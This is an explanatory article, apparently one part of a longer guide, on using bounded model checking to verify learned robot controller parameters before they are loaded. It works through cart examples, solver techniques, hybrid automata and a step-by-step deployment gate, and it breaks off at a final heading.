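# Bounded model checking of learned controller parameters before a robot uses them

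## What is checked before a robot uses newly learned parameters?

A robot's controller is the program that reads its sensors, usually many times a second, and sends a command to its motors after each reading. In a robot that learns, a learning algorithm sets some of the numbers in that program, called learned parameters. A controller may have only one, such as a gain that fixes how sharply the robot steers back towards a line, or millions, such as the weights of a large neural network. Each round of learning produces new values, and someone has to decide whether the robot may use them.

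Bounded model checking is one way to decide whether a robot should use newly learned parameters. An engineer puts the new values into a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings. A program then searches every behaviour of that model, up to a fixed number of steps, for one that breaks a safety rule. Model checking began in 1981 with work by Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and, independently, by Joseph Sifakis in France. Their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking* (2009), recounts how it moved from theory into routine use on large industrial systems. The bounded form followed in 1999. In *Safe and Effective Learning* (2010), Metta and Tacchella applied verification tools to a robot that had to learn to defend its goal at air hockey.

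### One robot and its 483 numbers

The Turtlebot 3 is a small, fairly cheap wheeled robot that is common in research laboratories. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to drive one past obstacles to a target without a map. At each step, the network receives nine numbers: seven distances from laser sensors set 30 degrees apart, the angle to the target and the distance to it. These pass through two layers of 16 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. The network's three outputs correspond to moving forward, turning left and turning right. It has 483 learned parameters (448 weights and 35 constants), which is very few for a modern neural network.

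The 483 parameters determine the robot's action for every possible sensor reading. This rule from readings to actions is called the policy. Learning changes only the parameters, not the sensors, motors or network layout. But changing the parameters can alter what the robot does in any situation.

The Turtlebot networks were trained by reinforcement learning, in which the robot acts, a formula assigns a reward to each step, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. The reward for each step was three times the distance gained towards the target, minus 0.001 to discourage delay. Reaching the target added 1, and hitting an obstacle subtracted 1.

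### Why a high success rate is not enough

The expected total reward is an average over runs, so a rare disaster may barely change it. If a policy collides in one run out of 10,000, and each collision changes the final reward from +1 to −1, collisions lower the average final reward by 0.0002. One unnecessary step in every run lowers the average total by 0.001, which is five times as much. The algorithm therefore raises the expected total more by removing that step than by removing the collisions. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that optimising a reward from experience provides no formal guarantee about the resulting controller.

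Amir and colleagues kept only the 780 Turtlebot policies that had succeeded in at least 96% of their training runs. They then checked each policy for any sensor reading that would make the robot drive forward into an obstacle when it could have turned away. They found such a reading for 752 of the policies, and the success rates had given no reason to prefer the other 28. The count does not measure how often a robot would meet one of these readings, which may be very rarely for some policies.

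More testing raises confidence in a policy, but slowly. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) gives the example of a policy that does more harm than good if it fails more than once per 100 million miles. A tester would need about 300 million miles without a failure to be 95% confident that the policy meets that limit. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) observe in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot policies, that trials on hardware take physical time and that one wrong action can damage the robot. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) argue in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* that success in training cannot show that a policy is ready for use if nobody has defined the conditions in which it will operate.

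### From the controller to the whole loop

Checking the policy alone can miss the danger, because a robot's action changes what it senses next. For example, a cart rolls towards a wall at 20 centimetres per step. Its policy has one learned parameter, the distance from the wall at which it starts to brake, and each step of braking lowers its speed by 5 centimetres per step. Learning has set the parameter to 69 centimetres, and the cart may start at any whole number of centimetres from 70 to 89 from the wall.

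The state of this system is the information needed to work out what happens next, which here is the distance and the speed. A transition is one permitted move from a state to the next. In each transition, the distance shrinks by the current speed, and the speed drops by 5 if the cart is braking. If the cart starts at 75 centimetres, it stops 5 centimetres short of the wall. If it starts at 70, the policy does not brake at once, because 70 is more than 69. The distances then run 70, 50, 30, 15, 5, 0, and the cart touches the wall. It brakes at full force from 50 centimetres onwards, but the contact was already unavoidable after the first decision, five steps earlier. Kresse and colleagues likewise warn that a state can be free of any collision and yet leave no action that avoids one, as when a car is already going too fast to brake in time.

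This is why the check needs a closed-loop model, a mathematical description of controller, robot and surroundings together in which each action affects the next reading. In the notation of *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one such tool, the loop fits on a line:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

Here x(t) is the state at step t, π is the policy, and f describes how the robot and its surroundings respond to an action. The learned parameters are part of π, so changing them changes π and therefore the closed loop, even though f stays the same.

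Real motion is less predictable than the cart's. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore adds a disturbance to each transition. The disturbance can take any value in a stated set, so one state can have many successors. The model also specifies the possible starting states, the unsafe states at each step and the number of steps to cover. These specifications matter as much as the equations, because the model leaves out anything beyond them, such as a gust of wind stronger than any in the disturbance set.

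Finally, the check needs a rule that the robot must satisfy. One kind of rule, a safety property, states that some bad condition never occurs, for example that the cart's distance to the wall never reaches zero. A finite run is enough to show a violation, since the run can stop at the first bad state. No finite run can refute a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the robot reaches its target. A cart that never moves satisfies the safety property, so safety checks have to be combined with some measure of whether the robot does its job.

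### All runs of the model, or a sample of them

A test runs the system from one starting state and checks the result. With the braking distance at 69 centimetres, 19 of the cart's 20 starting distances end well. Ten tests from different starts, picked at random, miss the bad one half the time. Model checking automatically and exhaustively searches a model's behaviours for a violation of a property, so it covers all 20 starts. It either establishes that there is no violation or produces a counterexample. For a safety property, a counterexample is a concrete run of the model from a starting state to a bad state, such as the list of distances from 70 down to 0, with the speeds.

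Counterexamples are a large part of the method's appeal. Clarke and colleagues call them invaluable in debugging and say that some people use model checking only to find them. An engineer can use a counterexample to see where a failure starts and can replay it in a simulator.

Tests are still needed after an exhaustive search, because the search covers every run of the model, while a test on the physical robot involves the actual floor, battery and anything else the model leaves out. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003) report in *Bounded Model Checking* that users typically treat model checkers as a complement to testing and simulation. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends model checking before deployment alongside simulation and monitoring during operation.

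Checking every possible state is hard because there are so many of them. A counter with n binary digits has 2^n states, so each added digit doubles the work of a naive search. The nine inputs of the Turtlebot network, stored as 32-bit numbers, can take 2^288 combinations of values. Model checkers avoid visiting such combinations one at a time by reasoning about whole sets of states or by translating the question into a logical formula for a solver. These methods also eventually become impractical as the number of states grows. For sufficiently general models that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, no algorithm can always decide whether a bad state is reachable.

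Bounded model checking searches for a run of at most k steps that violates the property. If it finds none, the user can raise k and try again until a violation turns up, the problem becomes too hard, or k reaches a value known to be enough for that system. Biere and colleagues reported that, for the circuits of their day, the method outperformed its older rival only up to 60 to 80 steps. A robot that makes ten decisions a second completes 60 steps in six seconds.

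The cart example shows that the result can depend on k. The setting of 69 centimetres passes at depth 4, because the cart is still 5 centimetres from the wall after four steps, but it fails at depth 5. Checking five steps is enough for this small model because by then the cart has either hit the wall or stopped, whereas a robot that patrols a warehouse all day has no such natural end point.

### The gate

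The gate is the rule that new parameters are not loaded onto the robot until they have passed a stated check. Without this rule, the check would not protect the hardware, because nothing would depend on its result. The check takes the parameters exactly as the robot would run them, the closed-loop model, and the safety property. An engineer sets the check's depth and time limit in advance.

If the search covers all runs up to the chosen depth and finds no violation, the parameters pass and the robot may load them. If it finds a counterexample, the robot does not load them. Many tools replace the exact equations of motion with an over-approximation, a simpler model that includes every behaviour of the original and possibly some extra ones. A pass on the simpler model also holds for the original. A counterexample may come only from the extra behaviours, so failure to certify a controller does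 not prove it unsafe, as Kresse and colleagues stress.

The last possibility is that the check doesn't finish in time. This is common enough to plan for, as 9.6% of all queries in the Turtlebot study reached the 12-hour limit. A timeout doesn't show whether the parameters would pass, so a gate has to reject them. Otherwise, the robot would use the parameters that are hardest to check without knowing whether they pass. After a rejection, the robot usually keeps its previous parameters, which is sensible only if those passed the same check and the robot's surroundings still match the model.

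### Checking given numbers and searching for good ones

A gate checks parameters that already exist and does not search for better ones. For the cart, it checks whether a braking distance of 69 centimetres is safe, while a search would find that the safe distances are 70 centimetres or more. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms "verification" for checking an existing policy and "synthesis" for producing one that is correct by construction.

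Verification checks whether all runs are safe for given parameters. Synthesis means finding out whether any parameters exist that make all runs safe, so it includes the verification problem. One could try every value of a single whole-number parameter, but this is impossible with 483 numbers, let alone millions.

Another approach is safe reinforcement learning, which García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe as learning that aims at high reward while ensuring reasonable performance or respecting safety constraints, during training, in use or both. Such methods may well produce better candidates, but many do so without a proof, and their candidates can go through the same check as any others. Parameters retrained after a failure also need a new check because, as Kresse and colleagues point out, retraining changes the policy everywhere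 and may introduce new faults while removing the old one.

Anyone planning to check learned parameters before a robot uses them first needs to know who writes the model, how a program searches all its runs, and where the check fits between the end of learning and the first movement. The next question is how much computation the check needs. Akinwande and colleagues still call scale the central obstacle, since the best tools cannot yet handle the network sizes and complicated motion of real autonomous systems. The last question is what passing the check shows. A pass covers a fixed number of steps, in a model, against a property that somebody wrote down. Wan and colleagues say the credibility of formal checks depends on how well the criteria, the estimates of the robot's state and the assumptions about its motion represent the actual task.

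## How does a bounded model checker turn the question into a formula?

A bounded model checker covers all the starting states of the robot's model with one logical formula, instead of running the model from each state in turn. The formula can be true if and only if the model has a bad run of at most k steps. The checker gives the formula to a solver, a general-purpose program that searches for values that make a formula true. Any values the solver finds describe a bad run. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the model has no bad run of at most k steps.

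### A cart that reacts one step late

Take a cart that follows a line on the floor. Its offset x is its distance from the line, positive on one side and negative on the other. Ten times a second, the controller steers the cart back by K times the offset, and the gain K is its only learned parameter. The sensor reading takes one step to arrive, however, so the controller corrects the previous offset instead of the present one:

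x(t+1) = x(t) − K x(t−1)

The cart starts at rest at any offset from −1 to 1, so its previous offset equals its present one. It must never be more than 2 from the line.

Suppose learning has set K to 1.1. Without the delay, this would be a very good value, because each step would turn an offset x into x − 1.1x = −0.1x, removing nine tenths of the error. With the delay, the cart keeps correcting errors it has already removed. From an offset of 1, the first correction takes it to −0.1, almost onto the line. The second still responds to the old reading of 1 and pushes the cart to −1.2.

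Predicting the next offset takes two numbers, the present offset x and the previous offset p. The state s is therefore the pair (x, p), and three conditions describe the model:

- Init(s): −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and p = x
- Step(s, s′): x′ = x − 1.1p and p′ = x
- Bad(s): x > 2 or x < −2

Init describes the starting states, and Bad describes the unsafe ones. Step links a state to the next one, whose values are marked with a prime.

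### One copy of the model for every step

For depth k, the checker gives each moment of the run its own set of variables, from s0 to s(k), and joins the conditions together. The sign ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or":

Init(s0) ∧ Step(s0, s1) ∧ … ∧ Step(s(k−1), s(k)) ∧ (Bad(s0) ∨ … ∨ Bad(s(k)))

The formula is true when s0 is a starting state, every later state follows from the one before it, and at least one of the states is bad. At depth 14, the cart's formula has 15 states, and therefore 30 unknown numbers, linked by 14 copies of Step. The solver has to find numbers that meet all the conditions at once, but it can work on them in any order. It can work backwards from a bad state as easily as forwards from a starting state, which a simulator cannot do.

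The learned parameter appears only as the constant 1.1 inside Step, so another round of learning changes only that constant. This can be a one-line edit in the model checker that Yu, Lee and Bae describe in *STLmc*, where users declare a model's fixed numbers with lines such as "const k1 = 0.015". For a neural network policy, Step contains the network's whole calculation, with all its weights as constants.

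Fixing K also makes the formula easier to solve. With K = 1.1, every condition on the cart is linear, meaning it only adds unknowns and multiplies them by constants. If K were unknown too, each step would multiply two unknowns, and x(14) would be the starting offset times a polynomial of degree seven in K. A search for good parameters has to solve these harder formulas because K is unknown, but a gate only checks a value of K that has already been chosen.

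Two details of the formula are easy to get wrong. One is that Bad has to cover every step. Some versions, including the one Eggers, Kalinnik and colleagues give in *Challenges in Constraint-based Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, apply it only to the last state. That works if the user runs the check for every depth from 0 upwards. If the user went straight to depth 15, the cart would pass even though it was outside the limit one step earlier, because by step 15 it is on its way back and no start puts it further out than 1.36.

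A mistake in Step can make everything pass. If an engineer writes two conditions that contradict each other, no values satisfy Step, so the formula can never be true and the solver reports no violation at any depth. Biere and colleagues rule this out in their 2003 survey by assuming that there is at least one starting state and that every state has a successor. An engineer can test for the problem by deleting the Bad part and having the solver search for any run. If it finds none, the model is broken and a pass is not evidence that the controller is safe.

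### What the two answers mean

A formula is satisfiable if some values make it true and unsatisfiable if none do. At depth 13, the cart's formula is unsatisfiable, so no start between −1 and 1 takes the modelled cart past the limit within 13 steps. At depth 14 it is satisfiable, and the solver returns values for all 15 states. Read in order, these values are the counterexample. The run from an offset of 1 looks like this:

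| Step | Time (s) | Offset x | Room left to the limit, 2 − \|x\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1000 | 1.9000 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −1.2000 | 0.8000 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −1.0900 | 0.9100 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2300 | 1.7700 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.4290 | 0.5710 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.1760 | 0.8240 |
| 7 | 0.7 | −0.3959 | 1.6041 |
| 8 | 0.8 | −1.6895 | 0.3105 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.2540 | 0.7460 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.6044 | 1.3956 |
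| 11 | 1.1 | 1.9839 | 0.0161 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 1.3190 | 0.6810 |
| 13 | 1.3 | −0.8633 | 1.1367 |
| 14 | 1.4 | −2.3141 | −0.3141 |

The cart swings from side to side, and each swing is wider than the last: 1.20, 1.43, 1.69, 1.98 and then 2.31. Because the model is linear, each later offset is proportional to the start. The offset at step 14 is −2.3141 times the start, so the cart breaks the limit from every start whose absolute value exceeds 2/2.3141, or about 0.864. The solver may return any of these starts, not just 1. For example, it could return 0.9, which leads to an offset of −2.08.

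A user who raises the depth one step at a time also learns that the shortest failure takes 14 steps. In *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (1999), Biere, Cimatti and colleagues introduced the method and counted finding the shortest counterexample among its main advantages, since short counterexamples are easier to understand.

A run that satisfies the formula proves that the model can violate the property, whatever happens later in the run. An unsatisfiable formula only rules out violations up to the depth checked. For example, this model passes at depth 13 with a gain that makes its swings grow without limit.

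A liveness property would need a longer formula. A finite run can show that something good never happens only if it returns to one of its own earlier states, so that it could repeat forever. The 1999 paper gives the example of a three-bit register that should be empty after three shifts, but a bug makes it take in a 1 each time instead of a 0. The counterexample is a register full of ones, which the next shift leaves unchanged. The formula for a liveness property therefore requires the last state to lead back to an earlier one. The checker can drop this condition for a safety property, as the 2003 survey explains.

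### From bits to real numbers

The method began with digital circuits, whose states consist of bits. Each bit becomes a true-or-false variable, and a SAT solver decides whether any combination of values makes the formula true. Roughly, it tries a value for one variable, works out what else must then hold, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Older model checkers stored whole sets of states in compact graphs called binary decision diagrams (the BDDs in the 1999 title), which could grow too large for a computer's memory. A SAT solver doesn't store these sets, because it only has to find one bad run.

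In their 2003 survey, Biere and colleagues work through a small case at depth 2. Two programs share a resource and must never use it at the same time. Two bits record which of them is using it, so the start is 00 and the bad state is 11. Biere and colleagues add a faulty transition from 10 to 11, write out two copies of the transition condition, and obtain the satisfying values 00, 10, 11, which are the counterexample in the same form as the cart's table.

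A robot's offset is a number, but one can encode it in, say, 32 bits and describe subtraction by the circuit that performs it. *Formal Modeling and Analysis for Interactive Hybrid Systems* (Bass, Feigh and colleagues, 2011) notes that this takes a lot of computation when a model has many numerical variables. The alternative is an SMT solver, which handles arithmetic as well as yes/no variables. It can treat x as a real number with infinitely many possible values, and the paper reports that this is often faster than the encoding in bits.

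In the cart example, depth 14 has 15 states, and each can be bad in two ways, above 2 or below −2, so there are 30 possible ways to fail. The yes/no part of the solver picks one, and the arithmetic part tests whether it is compatible with all the other conditions. If the choice is x(11) > 2, the start would have to exceed 2/1.9839, or about 1.008, which contradicts Init, so the solver rejects that choice and tries another. If the choice is x(14) < −2, any allowed start above 0.864 works, and the search ends. At depth 13, all 28 choices lead to contradictions.

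For linear conditions like these, the checker's arithmetic is exact, but the robot's involves rounding. A controller that stores K as a 32-bit number uses about 1.10000002 instead of 1.1, and it rounds again after every multiplication. An encoding in bits can reproduce this rounding, but one in real numbers omits it unless the engineer adds a small error term to Step. The difference is far too small to matter for the cart, but it could change the result for a model that barely passes.

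Even an exact solver can return an unrealistic counterexample if the model leaves out physical constraints. Bass and colleagues used deliberately crude physics to model a known problem in older Airbus autopilots, in which a system that protects against excessive speed could make the aircraft climb while the pilots meant to descend. The first counterexample contained an unexpected climb, but it arose because the airspeed jumped from 200 to 401 in a single step, and a little later the aircraft was flying at zero speed. No constraint in the model ruled this out. The researchers then added a condition that airspeed may change by at most 10 per step and tightened the link between pitch and altitude. The next counterexample was a believable version of the real problem. The pilots extended the flaps, which lowered the permitted speed, and the protection system responded with a climb.

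### Searching with boxes

Modeling most robots takes more than linear arithmetic. A wheeled robot that drives a distance d at heading θ moves d·cos θ along one axis and d·sin θ along the other, and the exact methods for linear conditions do not apply to sines and cosines. Fränzle and colleagues (2007) handled such functions in *Efficient Solving of Large Non-linear Arithmetic Constraint Systems with Complex Boolean Structure* by building interval arithmetic directly into a SAT solver. Their algorithm, iSAT, became the core of the bounded model checker *HySAT*.

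An interval solver gives each unknown a range of values instead of a single value, and together these ranges form a box. The solver alternates between pruning, which removes parts of the box that cannot contain a solution, and splitting, which divides a box in two so the solver can examine each half separately.

Pruning alone can be enough to rule out a violation, without trying any individual starting offset. For example, the solver may need to check whether the cart can be beyond 2 after one step. Before pruning, x(0) and p(0) both lie between −1 and 1, and x(1) is at least 2. Rearranging the condition x(1) = x(0) − 1.1p(0) gives x(0) = x(1) + 1.1p(0). The right-hand side is at least 2 − 1.1 = 0.9, so x(0) must lie between 0.9 and 1. Since the cart starts at rest, p(0) lies in the same range. Then x(1) is at most 1 − 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.01, but it must be at least 2. No value of x(1) remains,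 so the box is empty and the solver has proved that this violation is impossible.

At depth 14 there are real solutions, so pruning cannot empty the box and the solver has to split it. For starts from 0 to 1, it first splits at 0.5. From the lower half, the cart gets no further than 1.16 at step 14, so the solver discards that half. It splits the rest at 0.75. The starts from 0.5 to 0.75 reach at most 1.74, so it discards these too. One more split, at 0.875, gives a box from 0.875 to 1 in which every start is bad, with offsets at step 14 from −2.02 to −2.31. A real solver would need more splits because it bounds each equation separately, which gives ranges wider than the true ones.

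If pruning empties a box, that box contained no solution, because pruning removes only values that cannot be part of one. A box that stays non-empty does not prove that a solution exists. Eggers and colleagues explain that an equation such as x = y·z generally holds only at single points, not throughout a box, so a solver may keep splitting boxes forever without finding such a point. iSAT therefore stops once the boxes are narrower than a set width and returns the remaining box as an approximate solution. That box may contain a true counterexample or only come close to one.

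To check whether a counterexample is real, Ishii and colleagues, in *An Interval-based SAT Modulo ODE Solver for Model Checking Nonlinear Hybrid Systems*, use interval Newton methods, which can prove that a box contains exactly one solution. For a model without random disturbances, like the cart's, it is simpler to pick a starting state from the box and calculate the run. If the run breaks the limit by more than the rounding error, the counterexample is real.

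The user of the solver dReal chooses a small positive number δ, and the solver returns one of two results: either the formula is false, or a version of it with every condition loosened by δ is true. In *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014) built the model checker dReach on top of dReal and named the two results "safe" and "δ-unsafe". A "safe" result holds for the exact model, while "δ-unsafe" means that the system would break the rule under some disturbance of size δ in its equations. When the exact model is safe and the loosened one is not, the solver may give either answer.

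Limiting the number of steps does not always make exact answers computable, even for simple kinds of model. But Gao and colleagues prove that with any δ above zero, there is an algorithm that always finishes for a very wide class of models, including those with sines, exponentials and most differential equations. They also argue that an engineer should treat a δ-unsafe system as unsafe anyway, since no physical robot follows its equations exactly.

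That argument is persuasive for a small δ, but the error in the robot's position can be much larger than δ, because the solver loosens each equation separately and the errors add up over the run. Gao and colleagues used δ = 0.01 for a model of a quadcopter. With the same value, the loosened conditions could shift the cart's offset at step 11 by as much as 0.24. The true peak there is 1.98, so the solver could return "δ-unsafe" at depth 11 for a model that passes an exact check at depth 13. With δ = 0.0001, the shift is below 0.003 and the only correct answer is "safe". A user who gets "δ-unsafe" can therefore lower δ and run the check again, although the search will be harder.

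### Models that combine modes and motion

So far the cart has moved in jumps of a tenth of a second. Real motion is continuous, and it may also follow different equations at different times, as when a foot touches the ground or a gripper closes. A hybrid automaton describes both. It has a finite set of modes and a set of changing quantities such as position and speed. Each mode has a flow condition, usually a differential equation, for how the quantities change while the automaton stays in that mode. Jump conditions state when it may switch to another mode and what happens to the quantities when it does. An invariant condition for each mode states what must remain true there, and so forces a switch before the condition fails. (This is narrower than an invariant of the whole system, a set of states that the model never leaves.)

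A bouncing ball is the standard example, and Gao and colleagues give a version with air resistance. One mode covers the fall and the other the rise. The model jumps from the falling mode to the rising mode when the ball's height reaches zero, and at that moment the ball's speed shrinks by a fixed factor. It jumps back when the ball's speed reaches zero at the top.

The formula for a hybrid automaton has the same shape as before, except that each step is now a stretch of continuous motion followed by a jump. The duration of each stretch is also an unknown, up to a maximum that the user sets. Depth counts the jumps, so a run of depth k contains k + 1 stretches of motion. For the ball, Gao and colleagues report 66 variables and 22 differential equations at depth 10, and 126 variables and 42 equations at depth 20, which is six variables and two equations per stretch.

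To prune with a differential equation, the solver needs a region that is certain to contain every path from one box of states to the next. *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs*, published in 2013, developed a way to compute such regions for solvers like dReal. The region is an over-approximation, and a loose one lets false counterexamples through. Eggers and colleagues describe how the looseness can build up. When the solver draws a box around a tilted or curved set of states, the corners of the box contain states that the system can't reach. The next box must enclose everywhere the whole box moves, including those corners. For nonlinear equations, the boxes can quickly become too large to be useful. dReach had this problem with a system of only three equations and did not finish in reasonable time. Flow\*, a tool that computes reachable sets (all the states a model can be in), enclosed the same system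 tightly.

STLmc, a tool by Yu and colleagues, postpones this demanding computation. It first solves a version of the formula without the differential equations, which yields possible sequences of modes and jumps. It then passes these sequences to dReal, several at a time, to check whether continuous motion can follow any of them.

### What happens between two control steps

The cart's formula applies the safety rule only at the control steps, which occur ten times a second. Whether this is enough depends on how the cart moves between steps.

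If the cart moves at constant speed from one step to the next, nothing is lost. Its offset at any moment then lies between the two neighbouring values in the table, so if both are within the limit, everything between them is too. But a heavy cart cannot change speed instantly and would swing in a smooth curve. One such curve passes through every value in the table:

x(t) = 1.193 × 1.0488^t × cos(61.53°·t + 33.06°)

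Here t counts steps and need not be a whole number. The curve peaks at t = 11.2, where it reaches 2.03. It stays outside the limit for about a third of a step and is back inside well before step 12. The check at depth 13 passes because all 14 values it covers are within the limit, yet the cart has been too far from the line for about three hundredths of a second.

Checking more often shrinks such gaps but does not close them, whereas a safety margin can. If the cart never moves faster than v and the steps are h seconds apart, it can go at most vh/2 beyond the larger of two neighbouring values before it has to turn back. An engineer can subtract vh/2 from the limit and check the control steps against this stricter limit. This works well for a slow robot with a fast controller, but it is useless for this cart, which covers 2.18 between steps 12 and 13. The margin would be at least 1.09, which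 would lower the limit to at most 0.91. Since the cart may start at 1, the check would fail before the cart moved.

The more precise way is to put the motion into the formula. The engineer adds a clock to the hybrid automaton, and a differential equation moves the cart while the clock runs from 0 to 0.1 seconds. The mode's invariant does not let the clock go past 0.1, so a jump has to occur then. In that jump, the controller takes its reading, sets the next command and resets the clock to zero. Every stretch of motion therefore lasts exactly one control period, except the last, which the solver can end at any time within the period. The solver applies Bad at the end of that stretch, so if the cart breaks the rule at t = 11.2, the solver can stop the run there. With the smooth cart, the check would therefore fail at depth 11 instead of depth 14.

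Another option is to require a margin. STLmc takes a robustness threshold, and a run passes only if it satisfies the property by more than that threshold at all times up to the bound. The last column of the table gives this margin for the cart's rule. Even if the cart moved in straight lines between its control steps, a threshold of 0.05 would reject K = 1.1 at step 11, where the margin is only 0.016. The threshold rejects parameters that pass only narrowly, as K = 1.1 does at depth 13, but it does not replace a model of the motion between steps. The smooth curve exceeds its neighbouring values by 0.05 here and could exceed them by more on another robot.

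## What are the steps between the end of learning and the robot's first move?

A gate for learned parameters has seven steps:

1. The person running the training saves a copy of the learned parameters and freezes it.
2. A program converts the copy to the number format that the robot's controller uses.
3. A script writes the converted numbers into the closed-loop model.
4. A safety engineer sets the starting states, what people and objects in the model may do, the safety property and the depth.
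5. The model checker runs, with a time limit.
6. If it finishes and finds no violation, a loading program copies the parameters to the robot.
7. After any other result, the robot keeps the last parameters that passed.

The engineer should settle step 4 before training ends, because someone who already has promising parameters may be tempted to choose starting states that those parameters can handle.

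### Freezing, exporting and inserting the numbers

Many learning programs keep adjusting the controller's parameters indefinitely. If a gain changes while the checker runs, the robot may end up with a value that nobody has checked. The frozen copy must also contain everything else that affects the robot's actions. For example, a neural network controller often rescales its sensor readings by an average and a spread that it updates as it runs, so the copy must include both numbers. During reinforcement learning, a robot picks some actions at random to find out where they lead, and engineers often switch this off afterwards. If they leave it on, the model has to include every action the robot might pick.

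The gap between the end of learning and the robot's first move can be very short. *Test Your Skills Against an AI Air Hockey Robot* describes a student team at the University of British Columbia that trained an air hockey policy entirely in a simulator. The team then loaded the policy onto a physical robot, which played a human without any tuning on the real table. In such a project, the model check belongs just before the policy is loaded onto the robot.

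The checker has to use the numbers as the robot will store them. The line-following cart reacts one step late and must stay within 2 of the line. Suppose it has a cheap controller that stores its gain K in eighths, and learning sets K to 1.07. This value passes the check at depth 14, because the cart stays within 1.85 of the line. But the controller rounds 1.07 to 1.125, and the cart can then be 2.29 from the line at step 11. Engineers often convert large neural networks to 8-bit numbers to make them run faster, and a check of the original weights doesn't cover the converted ones.

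It is safest for the script to read the numbers from the file that the robot will load. If someone copies them by hand, the old gain may stay in the model. The checker then passes the old gain a second time, and the robot loads the new one unchecked. A fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if any number changes, guards against this. The script records the fingerprint with each pass, and the loading program accepts only files whose fingerprints are on record.

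### Where the robot may start and what people may do

The starting states should include every state in which the robot might begin to use the new parameters. A gain of 1.1 passed the check at depth 13 only because the model assumed that the cart starts at rest. If the cart loads the gain while moving, it might be 1 from the line after being 0.5 from it on the other side one step earlier. From there, it breaks the limit at step 10. The engineer can either add starting states in which the cart is moving or have the loading program wait until the cart stands still. Too large a set of starting states can make every gain fail. For example, if the set includes a cart 3 from the line, that cart is already in an unsafe state before it moves.

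The model should include what people and objects could do as well as what they will probably do. Zeestraten, Pereira and colleagues use both kinds of prediction for a robot that shares a workspace with a person. The robot bases its long-term plan on a task learned by demonstration and an estimate of where the person will be. A short-term over-approximation of the person's motion ensures the robot can cope with sudden or reflex movements. In simulation, the combination led to fewer safety stops than formal verification alone. A gate needs the over-approximation because even an unlikely movement can get someone hurt.

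In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) check agents in environments where the same action can have more than one outcome. If a model gives a person only one path across the room, a successful check covers only that path.

With more cautious assumptions, the check rejects more parameters. Suppose a robot needs 0.3 seconds to react and stop. If the model allows a person's hand to approach at 1 metre per second, the hand can cover 30 centimetres in that time, so the robot has to stay at least that far away. At 2 metres per second, the minimum distance is 60 centimetres, and many parameters that suit close work with people will fail. Lowering the assumed speed would let them pass, but Fulton and Platzer point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* that verification gives confidence only if reality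 matches the model.

### Choosing the property and the depth

A safety aim has to become a condition on the numbers in the model. CHRIS, a European research project on robots that cooperate with people, includes smooth, predictable movement in its definition of physical safety (*Second Year Project Summary*). A checker can't use this aim until someone decides, for example, that the robot's hand must never exceed 0.25 metres per second within half a metre of a person. If that speed could still injure someone, passing the check is of little use. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Shahbeigi, 2025) says that engineers need to be able to demonstrate that such requirements are sufficient and valid, and that traditional ways of setting requirements may not suit machine learning well.

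A mistake in writing the condition can also produce a property that cannot fail. The cart is in a bad state when x > 2 or x < −2. If the engineer types "and" instead of "or", every gain passes, because no number is both above 2 and below −2 and so no state counts as bad.

The depth should cover the whole time the robot will rely on the pass. *Verification of Agents learning through Reinforcement*, by Pathak, Metta and colleagues, describes an air hockey simulator in which the arm receives a command every 20 milliseconds. On a table two metres long, a puck moving at 4 metres per second crosses in 25 of these steps, while one moving at 1 metre per second takes 100. A depth of 25, chosen with only the hardest shots in mind, would leave out the last three quarters of the slow shot. Even a depth of 100 covers only one shot, unless the arm always returns to one of the starting states before the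 next shot begins.

### Testing the check itself

If a mistake in the set-up makes everything pass, the engineer may not notice, because a pass is what everyone hopes for. To find such mistakes, the engineer can send a plainly dangerous gain through the whole procedure, from the exported file to the checker's result. A gain of 2 works well for this because it takes the cart from an offset of 1 to −3 in two steps. The table gives the results at depth 14 for this gain and for 1.1, which is less obviously dangerous, when the set-up contains a mistake.

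| Mistake in the set-up | Result for K = 1.1 | Result for K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fails at step 14 | Fails at step 2 |
| Starting range typed as 1 ≤ x ≤ −1, which contains no numbers | Passes | Passes |
| "And" instead of "or" in the property | Passes | Passes |
| Limit entered in millimetres (2,000) when the model uses metres | Passes | Passes |
| Old gain of 0.9 left in the model | Passes | Passes |
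| Starting range of −0.5 to 0.5 instead of −1 to 1 | Passes | Fails at step 4 |
| Depth of 10 instead of 14 | Passes | Fails at step 2 |

With a gain of 2, the engineer finds four of the six mistakes, because the check passes a gain that should fail. The narrow starting range and the short depth go unnoticed because this gain is bad enough to fail anyway. A gain of 1.1 exposes all six mistakes because it only just fails. The engineer can find such a gain without the checker, since a simple simulation from an offset of 1 shows the violation at step 14.

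Even a test with the gain of 1.1 would miss some mistakes. If the starting range ended at 0.9 instead of 1, this gain would still fail the check, so the engineer would not notice the error. The test also would not reveal a wrong assumption about the floor or the motors. A second person has to review these choices, preferably someone who did not train the policy.

### Why a time-out counts as a refusal

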